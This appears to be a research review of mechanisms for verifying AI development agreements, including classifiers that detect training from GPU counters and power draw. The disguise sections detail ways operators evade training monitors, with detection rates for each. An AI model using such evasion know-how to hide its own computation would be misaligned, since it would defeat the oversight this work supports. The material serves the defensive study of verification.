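With an information barrier, an instrument takes detailed measurements but shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. The idea comes from proposals for inspecting nuclear warheads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) applies it to AI. One country would write a classifier, and another would run it on the prompts and replies of its own models. The country running the classifier could check that it sends back only a short answer, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". The same approach could work for a training detector, and in some designs the chip itself would produce the yes-or-no report.

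A method that examines everything can, in principle, disclose less than a coarse one that passes on its raw readings. A power meter that sends its readings straight to a rival government might reveal more than a sealed box that reads every prompt but reports only one word a month. The grades in the table assume that the verifier receives the evidence itself. An effective barrier would lower the grade for information in every row.

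With a barrier, the operator has to trust that the box sends nothing extra, and the verifier has to trust that the operator has not rigged it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al., 2026) addresses the operator's concern by splitting the light in the optical fibre that leads to the verifier, so that the operator gets a copy of everything sent and can check that it consists only of the expected hashes. If the verifier later challenges a hash, the data behind it go to a separate secure facility, which examines them without showing them to the verifier. The process described in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also ends with a controlled disclosure from an auditing environment.

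The verifier's worry is harder to settle. Kimpson compares recordings of permitted work to the reference warhead that inspectors would use to check other warheads. Just as the inspectors would have to be sure that the reference was a real warhead, the verifier must be sure that the recording contains only permitted work. If the operator slips training into it, the detector can stop flagging training, with no sign that anything is wrong. Keeping the verifier away from the raw signal makes that kind of tampering harder to spot.

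Yes-or-no answers also reveal more when there are many of them. One answer every five seconds gives 17,280 a day for each chip, which is enough to show when training starts, how long it lasts and how often the operator starts again. Daley makes this point about the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Releasing one answer per site per day would hide much of this but delay any warning.

A barrier protects an operator's data only until a check returns a bad result. Under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, material marked "not permitted" could go to a multinational committee for closer inspection on machines with no network connection. Each false alarm would then expose an innocent operator's data to people who had no reason to see it, so how invasive a detector is depends partly on its false-alarm rate.

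Governments might not want any barrier between themselves and the information that monitoring collects. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the coalition's technical body to pass everything it receives, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, unfiltered to the United States and China. This would help each government reach its own conclusions without trusting an international body, but it would also give each a detailed record of the other's AI industry.

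### Does more assurance always expose more secrets?

Daley argues that this conflict does not depend only on which instrument is used. The essay describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare training runs above some amount of computation in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Each government needs access to the other's chips to be confident that the other is complying. But the same chips may serve customers, research, intelligence agencies and the military, so access to monitor one use exposes the others. Each side therefore restricts access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and renews the fear of spying. Daley thinks better analysis doesn't break the cycle, because software that can find a hidden training run can also find secrets in the same data.

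The historical case is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each visit would have offered reassurance but also a chance to spy. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a calculation. The two sides also disagreed on other matters, including how inspections should work. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checks.

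The case also suggests a limit to the argument. The governments argued over inspections because the remote signal was ambiguous. If seismographs had separated every explosion from every earthquake, inspectors would have had much less to check. A clear remote signal would likewise leave less to inspect on chips. When nobody was disguising anything, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier distinguished training from other work with 98% accuracy, using readings taken far too slowly to reveal anyone's text. A verifier can therefore answer that narrow question with a good deal of assurance from very little detail.

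Daley's trade-off applies again when the operator cheats. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught as little as 43% of training under the hardest disguise when its training data did not include that disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 98% of training under a similar disguise, but they used a much faster probe mounted at the chip. Such a probe requires physical access and produces the kind of signal that has leaked architecture in the past. The two experiments differed in too many ways for an exact comparison, but they suggest that confidence against a determined operator requires more invasive monitoring than confidence against an honest one.

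The trade-off is steeper for a verifier who wants to know how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in that time at its declared number format. For NVIDIA's A100 chip, power alone gave a worst case of 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. In their most restrictive case, where the verifier can also re-run the declared work under matching conditions, the worst case fell to 5.9%. Re-running the work requires the operator's code, model and data, so the operator has to disclose them, at least to the facility that re-runs the work, to provide this extra assurance.

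A barrier could weaken this link by letting the verifier learn only the answer, even if the facility learned a great deal. Daley calls this property "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, and that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else. Daley says it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state. The cycle is therefore not inevitable, but avoiding it depends on technology that nobody has tested under those conditions.

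The argument matters much less for a cloud provider checking its customers. The provider already owns the machines, reads the counters and sends the bills, so checking whether a customer is training a model gives it little new information, but does change who else receives that information.

Between rival states, even a working barrier may not be enough. Panda thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political rather than technical and expects the same for AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley draws on their comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, with biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a pathogen. AI data centres fall in between, since they are as conspicuous as silos but civilian and military users share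 their chips. Daley proposes that governments, laboratories and chip makers jointly test what candidate monitors detect and what they leak before anyone negotiates a treaty. Similar groundwork for the test-ban treaty took scientists two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

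## Classifying workloads from cloud records and chip counters

A cloud provider can start checking what its customers do without installing anything, because it already keeps records for billing, finding faults and catching fraud. Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies, held six interviews with commercial providers, and sorted these records by how useful they would be to a verifier and how easily a customer could falsify them.

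| Record | Examples | Do providers keep it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, payment card | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Chips rented, hours of use | Yes | Almost impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing the job, probably making it slower |
| Server readings | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Only by changing the job, probably making it slower |
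| Contents of the job | Code, data, settings | No | Unclear |

Billing records are crude, but they are sometimes enough to rule out a large training run. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, even if every chip runs at its rated speed throughout. That is a thirteenth of 10^26, so the provider can rule out a run of 10^26 operations without knowing what the chips did. Heim and colleagues call such estimates compute accounting. Readings from the chips lower the estimate, because real jobs run well below the rated speed, but it is still only an upper limit on the size of any single job, since the customer may have run several.

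For the few remaining customers, whose clusters are large enough to matter, the provider has to work out the type of job as well as its size. Heim and colleagues expect the load on a chip's processors to stay fairly constant in training and to vary in inference. The number format helps separate AI from most scientific computing, which uses more precise arithmetic. The most direct evidence of training would be the weights changing in memory. Heim and colleagues think a customer could hardly avoid this, because efficient training has to rewrite the weights, but providers currently have no way to observe it.

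They suggest combining these signs with the customer's own account. A provider would list which types of cluster it rents out could train a frontier model, run known jobs on each type, and use the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier. It would then ask customers on those clusters what they were running, compare their answers with the classifier's output, and follow up when the classifier was unsure.

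When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the evidence that workloads could be classified this way was indirect. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from MIT's Supercloud system could tell ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy, but that is a different task from telling training from inference. Heim and colleagues also doubted that such results would carry over to a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary more than in research datasets. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

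### Runs split across providers

A customer who wants to stay under a reporting threshold could split a training run among several accounts or providers. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing a large bank transaction into amounts too small to report.

Heim and colleagues think it would be hard to keep the next generation of frontier models below the threshold by splitting training among providers. Each generation usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above existing models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers, and few providers have enough chips. The argument is weaker for smaller increases, since a run of twice the threshold would need only three providers.

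Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that providers catch split runs by pooling their records.

1. Each provider compares every large job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as "training", as does any job that the customer declares to be training. A job that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training".
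2. The threshold for total operations is much lower than the legal one (10^24 if the law says 10^26), because the job might be one piece of a larger run.
3. Providers report these jobs to a central body, using an identifier for each customer in place of a name.
4. The central body adds up each customer's successive jobs, along with any simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the sum passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough, someone inspects the customer more closely.

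Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model under it would take three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For 10^26 operations in three years, the limit is about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 3,100 H100s at the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume.

The plan depends on each provider classifying its own jobs, since the central body can add up only the jobs that providers flag. But the classifier that Seferis and Fist describe makes little attempt to separate training from inference. At 34% utilisation, 1,000 H100s pass 10^24 operations in about five weeks whatever they are doing, so every sizeable chatbot service would count as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect too often than miss a run, and they expect the rule to affect only a few large companies. A classifier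 that could recognise inference would spare honest companies those inspections, but a dishonest company could try to make its training look like inference.

Thresholds are harder to fool because, as Seferis and Fist argue, a customer can add fake activity to a training run but cannot remove the computation, speed and bandwidth that the run needs. This argument is convincing for computation but less so for bandwidth, because some training methods exchange about 500 times less data than usual. Researchers had tried these methods on models of up to a billion weights, using four servers. Seferis and Fist think the exchange would still be visible at frontier scale, but they concede that their approach fails if separate sites can train a frontier model with almost no communication.

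Pooling records also assumes that the provider is independent of the developer. A developer that runs its own data centres has a reason to falsify its records, and Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator instead.

### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could recognise training from readings that every recent NVIDIA chip already produces. They used NVIDIA's monitoring library, NVML, to record nine counters once a second: how busy the processors and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the GPU over its connection to the host computer.

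They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulation. The training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and 421 of them were disguised.

Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers for each. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Others measure how regularly the power draw repeats, or how quickly memory use grows and then levels off. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees (here 400), then labeled each window as training or not. Each tree reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers, and the forest outputs the majority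 label.

Changes over time matter because a snapshot is often ambiguous. Rahman and Tajdari also measured how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory, a standard way to characterise a program. On an H100, 101 of the 286 non-training configurations they tried fell within the range for training. Some prefill was almost indistinguishable from training by this measure.

The random forest gave these results on runs that it had not learned from:

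| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows with the correct label |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of windows labelled training that really were training |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows labelled training |
| False-alarm rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows wrongly labelled training |

These figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include nearly all the disguised ones, although the paper introduces them as results without disguises. The classifier had also been trained on other runs that used the same disguises. A cleaner test for an honest operator used only undisguised work and left out one workload at a time, so the classifier was never trained on the program it had to label. Average accuracy was 97.6%.

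Precision depends on how common training is. The published figures imply that slightly more than half of the windows were training. In a data centre that mostly runs inference, the same false-alarm rate would make a larger share of the alarms false. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a user can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. A regulator looking for covert training might accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would probably want fewer.

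Shorter windows made little difference to accuracy, which was still 98.15% with only five seconds of data (about five readings from each counter). The type of classifier mattered more. Logistic regression, which weighs each number separately and adds up the results, reached only 89.8%. Much of the evidence must therefore lie in combinations of readings, such as power draw that varies in a certain way while memory use stays flat.

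**Unfamiliar chips.** A regulator would not want to collect new recordings for every new NVIDIA chip. To test whether the classifier works on chips it was not trained on, Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine. For the B200, the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. Some scores for new workloads on a familiar chip were lower, which suggests that a new workload is a harder test than a new chip.

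The training data had to be varied. A classifier trained on a single model of data-centre GPU stayed above 90% on other data-centre GPUs, but one trained on a single consumer card often did worse than chance on data-centre GPUs. It is not yet known whether the method works on other makers' chips, because Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA's. Other designs would need their own recordings.

The experiment was also limited in size, as every run used at most eight GPUs in a single server, while frontier training uses thousands of servers. Rahman and Tajdari also list serving many users at once among the workloads they did not imitate. This is a serious gap because a busy public chatbot is the kind of inference a verifier most needs to recognise. Decoding many replies together keeps a chip steadily busy, so such inference may look more like training than the inference in the experiment did.

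### Five rounds against disguises

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training, measured how many got past the classifier, and retrained it with the new examples. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier was trained on examples of a family, it caught every further run that used that family.

A real operator would try to use a disguise that the verifier has not seen. Leave-one-strategy-out testing simulates this. For each of the 20 families of disguise, the researchers train the classifier on all the other runs, including those that use other disguises, and test it on the family they left out. The detection rate averaged 95.2% over the 18 families designed without using knowledge of the classifier. Including the two families designed using that knowledge, the average was 92.2%.

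The table gives detection rates for each round under three conditions. The last column is the leave-one-strategy-out test.

| Round and kind of disguise | Classifier that had seen no disguises | Classifier from the previous round | Classifier that had seen every other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing how heavily the job uses the chip | 6–96% | Same classifier | 59–100% |
| 2. Using less memory, or imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
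| 3. Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4. Combined disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Disguises across several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5. Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The averages count every family equally, but an operator would choose the disguise that worked best, so they make detection look more reliable than it would be. For an operator without inside knowledge, the best disguise was training at low utilisation, which the classifier caught 59% of the time. For one with inside knowledge, it was a form of low-rank adaptation mixed with other work, which the classifier caught 43% of the time.

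Leave-one-strategy-out testing may also be too easy, because the disguises in each round resemble one another. When the classifier faced one way of mixing training with inference, it had usually already learned from another. The middle column is arguably a better guide to how a verifier would handle a new kind of disguise. In that column, the classifier caught only about half of the training in round 3, slightly less than a classifier that had seen no disguises. It missed even some multi-GPU disguises more than a quarter of the time before it had seen anything like them. But the earlier classifiers had less data and fewer measurements than the final one, so this column probably understates what a mature system could do.

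The situation in round 5 could be more ordinary than Rahman and Tajdari suggest when they call it a disaster for governance, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. They have released their own classifier, and a state that lets foreign software monitor its chips will probably insist on examining that software first. An operator with its own GPUs could also train a similar classifier and practise against it. A verifier would therefore be safer assuming that the operator knows how the classifier works. Retraining still helped, since the classifier then caught every disguise it had been trained on, but another experiment is needed to show whether knowledgeable attackers run out of new disguises or keep finding them.

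The multi-GPU result matters most for rules on large training runs. Four families of disguise used up to eight GPUs, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of these disguised runs in the leave-one-strategy-out test. Rahman and Tajdari think training on several GPUs is easier to recognise because the chips must exchange gradients and other data. They write that the classifier learned to spot this traffic on NVLink, the fast link between GPUs in a server. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have detected it indirectly, perhaps from how the exchange interrupts the chips' other work.

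Missing a job on a single GPU is less serious than missing a larger one. Even at full speed, one H100 would need about four months to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval. But the attackers who had knowledge of the classifier used it only on single-GPU jobs, so it is unknown how much that knowledge would help on larger ones. Rahman and Tajdari also tried only disguises written in ordinary PyTorch, the standard software for building models, not changes to the low-level programs that run on the chip.

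In one set of disguised training runs, the chip sat idle for up to 95% of the time. A training run with that much idle time would need 20 times as many chips or take 20 times as long, so a run that normally occupies 60,000 H100s for 90 days would take nearly five years on the same chips. This supports Rahman and Tajdari's view that such disguises make no economic sense at frontier scale. A company with real customers could waste much less computing by hiding training among inference, because the inference would serve those customers. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much performance the attackers with inside knowledge gave up, and leave that to later work.

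### Can an operator hide the energy?

Rahman and Tajdari speculate that energy measurements may become more important as operators learn to fake other signs. Training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, so they argue that it also takes about three times as much energy. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer time, or train less, but cannot update the weights without using the energy.

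This shows that no disguise removes the extra energy training uses per token. But a verifier who cannot count the tokens could not identify training from its energy use, because a larger amount of inference could use just as much. The factor of three is also rough, because a chip in decode spends much of its energy fetching weights from memory, and a given amount of energy does not correspond to a fixed amount of computing.

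The researchers' own design relies less on energy than you would expect from the argument. The version they propose to deploy first separates AI from other work, then separates training from inference. The second stage uses the shape and rhythm of the readings and ignores the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, so that an operator can't fool it just by matching the usual levels for inference. The researchers added energy totals, along with other measurements, after round 3 to make the classifier harder to evade, but the paper does not isolate how much of the improvement came from the energy totals.

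Energy measurements may be more useful if a verifier meters the whole computer as well as the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 and measured its total power draw with a smart plug. During ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU's own reading. For four kinds of disguise, the difference was 180 to 230 watts because the disguise kept the CPU busy, which the GPU's counters cannot detect.

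The smart plug also gave an independent check on the power counter. In undisguised jobs, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the wall. Such checks are useful because NVIDIA publishes little about how accurate its chips' power and energy readings are. Kimpson and colleagues found a stated tolerance of 5% for power readings on two much older generations of chip, and none for the A100's total energy counter.

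### Looking more closely costs more

A verifier could learn more from a profiler, a tool that programmers use to find out why code runs slowly. Profilers read detailed counters for each small program that a GPU executes. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, to oversee models without looking at their contents.

Rahman and Tajdari contrast this monitor's slowdown of 1,200% to 5,300% with their own method. They report that the monitor used 24 counters and identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. Comparing the slowdowns is fair for continuous monitoring, but the accuracy figures measure different things. The code for the experiments, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests whether a model doing inference is larger or smaller than a stated size. With such a test, a customer could check that a cloud service is running the large model it charges for,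 and a regulator could check that a model is no bigger than its licence allows, but neither check would reveal training.

The slowdown matters less for occasional checks. The code needs only two generated tokens to test for a minimum size, one from prefill and one from decode. A verifier might therefore read low-overhead counters all the time and run a profiler briefly when something looked odd, although the operator would then know when it was being checked.

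### When the owner can forge the readings

All these results assume that the counter readings are genuine. This is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors its tenants, but a chip owner could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume protective hardware in that case, which is not standard today. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that software with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity.

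They tried to do without trusted counters altogether. In their scheme the verifier sends the GPU a problem to solve and measures how long the answer takes. The owner can lie about how busy a chip is, but a chip that is busy with something else will answer late. Three of their tests load different parts of the chip:

- a search for a number that satisfies a random condition, which thousands of processors can share
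- a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before
- multiplication of very large matrices, which uses the same specialised circuits as AI models

In each case, the researchers ran language models on the GPU at the same time and found that the answers came back later. Larger models generally caused longer delays.

In the remaining test, the verifier fills most of the GPU's memory with random data, which the owner cannot compress, and later asks at an unpredictable moment for a calculation that needs all of it. If the owner has moved the data out to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of such data, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect even over a network. In an experiment with a model of 72 billion weights, which was too big for the chip's memory, some of the data spilled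 out and the delay appeared.

This does address forgery, but for a narrower question than whether a chip is training or doing inference. Although Rahman and Tajdari describe their work as a way to detect training, the tests measure whether a chip is busy or its memory is full. The researchers ran the tests alongside language models doing inference, and they do not claim to separate inference from training. They leave measuring the rates of false alarms and missed detections to future work. The tests would be most useful for exposing a specific lie, such as a claim that certain chips are idle.

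The memory test could also restrict training more than inference. A 60-gigabyte block leaves 20 gigabytes free on an H100. That is enough to run a model with ten billion weights at two bytes per weight, but only enough to train one with 1.25 billion, because training commonly needs 16 bytes per weight. An owner could still spread a larger model over more chips, so the test would slow training without preventing it.

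The tests also burden operators in different ways. In ten-minute trials, the three that load the processors used extra power continuously and noticeably slowed the language models running beside them. The memory test hardly affected speed or power because it ran only about once a minute, but it permanently occupied most of the memory, which is a substantial burden for an operator serving large models. The scheme also can't identify the individual chip that answered, only the model of GPU, so an owner could use an undeclared H100 to answer for a declared one.

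### Sharing readings from public clusters

Even with trustworthy counters, researchers would lack realistic data to train a classifier on. Frontier laboratories have little reason to publish labelled recordings of what their large clusters do, while independent researchers can label everything they run but have only a few GPUs. A 2026 proposal would have publicly funded computing centres publish labelled counter data from their real jobs in a shared archive, where anyone could build classifiers and try to defeat them. Switzerland could start, since its Alps system has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips and was used to train Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are already public. The centres could later add power, network and other measurements from the same machines.

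Recordings from Alps could show whether a result from eight GPUs holds on thousands. Heim and colleagues warned that new algorithms and hardware would change the signs of training and that classifiers would need regular updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further and suggests that training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge. A continuing archive with recordings from every year would help track these changes, which no single experiment can do, and would show whether training and inference were becoming harder to separate.

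Participation would be voluntary, so the archive would mostly cover organisations that nobody suspects. It would contain few disguised runs unless researchers added them on purpose, and a research centre may serve too few users for its records to resemble those of a large commercial chatbot. A company could also join, publish some harmless readings, and then argue that it had already accepted enough oversight.

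## Recognising training from power draw

A verifier can avoid relying on counters that can be forged by putting its own sensor on the power cable. The sensor measures the power the chips are drawing at that moment, so software on the machine can't alter the readings or replay old ones. To mislead the verifier, the operator has to change the chips' workload or install equipment between the chips and the sensor.

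Power draw gives the verifier a single series of numbers, which contains less information than several counters would. The verifier also has to prevent tampering with the sensor and its data line. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how much a verifier can learn from power draw, one on a single chip and the other on the supply to a whole data centre.

### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp measured fluctuations in the current through the supply wires of one NVIDIA H200, sampling about ten million times a second. They used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that fits around a cable and picks up the changing magnetic field of the current inside. Such a coil can't register a steady current, and theirs missed anything slower than 34 cycles a second, so it couldn't measure how much power the chip used on average.

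The dataset contains 930 five-second recordings, ten of each workload. Of these, 680 cover inference and three kinds of training for each of seventeen open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. The three kinds of training are full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each optimizer update. The other 250 cover twenty-five non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory, Fourier transforms and sitting idle.

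The classifier uses one random forest to separate AI from other work and a second to separate training from inference. On models it had not learned from, it labelled 97% of recordings correctly, whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Its macro-averaged F1 score was 0.955. The F1 score of a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The macro average gives all three classes equal weight, so performance on inference affects the score as much as performance on training, even though there were fewer inference recordings.

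Nearly all the fluctuation in AI workloads was below 20,000 cycles a second, which is slow by the probe's standards, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200. The classifier therefore didn't need most of the samples. It was still 94.6% accurate with one in 256, or about 38,000 a second, so a verifier could use much cheaper electronics.

The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip waits on memory and the current briefly goes quiet. The inference recordings contain only forward passes like those in prefill and leave out decoding, the work most likely to be confused with the update. The test is still demanding in one respect, because the chip does heavy arithmetic in both training and prefill, and the verifier has to spot the backward pass and the update. But a real chatbot service also decodes, and decoding waits on memory too. A chip that alternates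 between prefill and decode might produce quiet moments that resemble optimizer updates, and the experiment cannot show how often that would cause a false alarm. It also used a single H200, so it's unknown how well the classifier would work on a different kind of chip.

### Disguises at the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The table gives the share they detected, as 95% confidence intervals that reflect variation among the models. They measured how much training slowed, relative to ordinary full fine-tuning, on four of the models.

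| Kind of disguise | Classifier that had seen no disguises | Classifier that had seen the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

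A training run that loses 28% of its speed takes 1.4 times as long to finish, and one that loses 69% takes 3.3 times as long.

The fourth disguise worked best because the optimizer update took up only about 1% of each recording. The classifier's 30 numbers describe the recording as a whole, so such a short event barely changes them. The added rule looks for the event directly. It measures the strength of the fluctuations, e, in half-millisecond slices and calculates the depth of the quietest moment:

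depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of e) / (median of e)

During steady forward and backward passes, the depth is close to 0. In recordings of the fourth disguise it was typically 0.68, meaning the current's fluctuations fell to about a third of their usual strength. The rule changes the label from inference to training if the depth passes a threshold and more than half of the remaining signal lies below 10,000 cycles a second. The second condition rules out idle chips, which produce mostly high-frequency noise.

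The rule raised detection to at least 98%, but that figure overstates how well it works. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule to catch this particular disguise, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle one they hadn't anticipated. They also chose the threshold so that none of their recordings of ordinary inference and non-AI workloads would trigger the rule. When they chose the threshold using some recordings and tested it on others, the rule added false alarms.

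The main drawback is that each GPU needs its own probe inside the server, so monitoring every chip in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take 100,000 probes. A meter where the electricity enters the building would be far easier to install and guard.

### The rhythm of a whole building

Such a meter might take ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the probe. It can register the cycle of training steps, though not an optimizer update on one chip, because thousands of chips go through that cycle together. When N chips raise and lower their power in sync, the total swing is N times one chip's, whereas the total grows only as √N if they fluctuate independently. For 10,000 chips, that is a factor of 10,000 rather than 100.

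Measurements support this reasoning. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different numbers of servers. The standard deviation of the power draw grew in proportion to the number of servers, as it should if their swings add up instead of cancelling. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at 667 watts per H100, measured from the grid, which comes to 67 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

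Any fluctuating signal is a sum of cycles of different frequencies, and its power spectrum shows how strong each one is. A training run that repeats a step every second adds a narrow peak, or line, to the spectrum at one cycle per second (1 hertz, or Hz). Inference should spread its fluctuations over a wide range of frequencies instead of producing a line, because servers add and drop customers' requests at every decoding step and the work never quite repeats.

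The line is hard to find because its frequency drifts. One overheated GPU or congested link can slow a whole run by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. In a spectrum of the whole recording, this drift spreads the line out until it no longer stands above its surroundings. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham address this problem with Viterbi tracking, a method borrowed from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which also look for faint, drifting tones.

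### Tracking a moving line

The method turns five minutes of meter readings into a single score.

1. Cut the recording into 16-second frames, starting a new one every 8 seconds. Five minutes gives 36 frames.
2. For each frame, calculate the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so the range that Kimpson and colleagues search, 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, contains 23 frequency bins.
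3. Convert the spectrogram into a contrast map. If S(k, j) is the strength in bin k of frame j, the contrast is L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j), where M(j) is the median strength in that frame. A contrast of 2 means that the bin is about 7.4 times as strong as the median. This step removes changes that affect all frequencies at once, such as a general rise in activity.
4. Find the path through the map, with one bin per frame, that collects the most contrast while moving as little as possible.

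The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and λ is the penalty for moving by one bin. Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1. A path can therefore follow a drifting line if the line is bright enough to pay for the moves.

The following map has invented contrasts, and is cut down to four frames and four bins.

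| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | **2.6** |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.3 | 0.5 | **2.4** | 0.6 |
| 0.8750 Hz | **2.5** | **2.2** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8125 Hz | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The values along the path in bold add up to 2.5 + 2.2 + 2.4 + 2.6 = 9.7. The path moves up by one bin twice, for a penalty of 2, so its score is (9.7 − 2)/4 = 1.93. A path that stays at 0.8750 Hz has no penalty, but its values add up to only 5.1, for a score of 1.28. A test for a fixed frequency has the same weakness, because it loses the line once the run speeds up.

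A full map has 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹, but a computer can find the best one in fewer than 20,000 comparisons. It works from left to right and keeps only the best path into each bin, because a worse path into the same bin stays worse whatever comes later.

Every recording has a best path, even if the path just links random bumps, so the verifier needs a threshold score. Kimpson and colleagues scored recordings without a large training run and set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of them exceeded. One such recording, of inference, scored 0.73.

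### Results on simulated power

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated one. A single large job took 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference. They deliberately made the simulated inference noisy, giving it more total fluctuation than training in the searched range but no line.

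When the operator was not trying to hide anything, the tracker detected all runs with little or moderate drift and 96% of those with the most drift. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on detection using the Neyman–Pearson principle, under which the best test for a given false-alarm rate compares how probable the recording is under each explanation. Their version used the average spectrum of each kind of work, which a real verifier would not know, and detected every run, at most four percentage points more than the tracker.

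The meter can be modest, but it has to be quick enough. It must take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because a meter needs at least two readings per cycle to register the cycle. With an averaging time of one second it fell to 32%, since the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out. (A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.)

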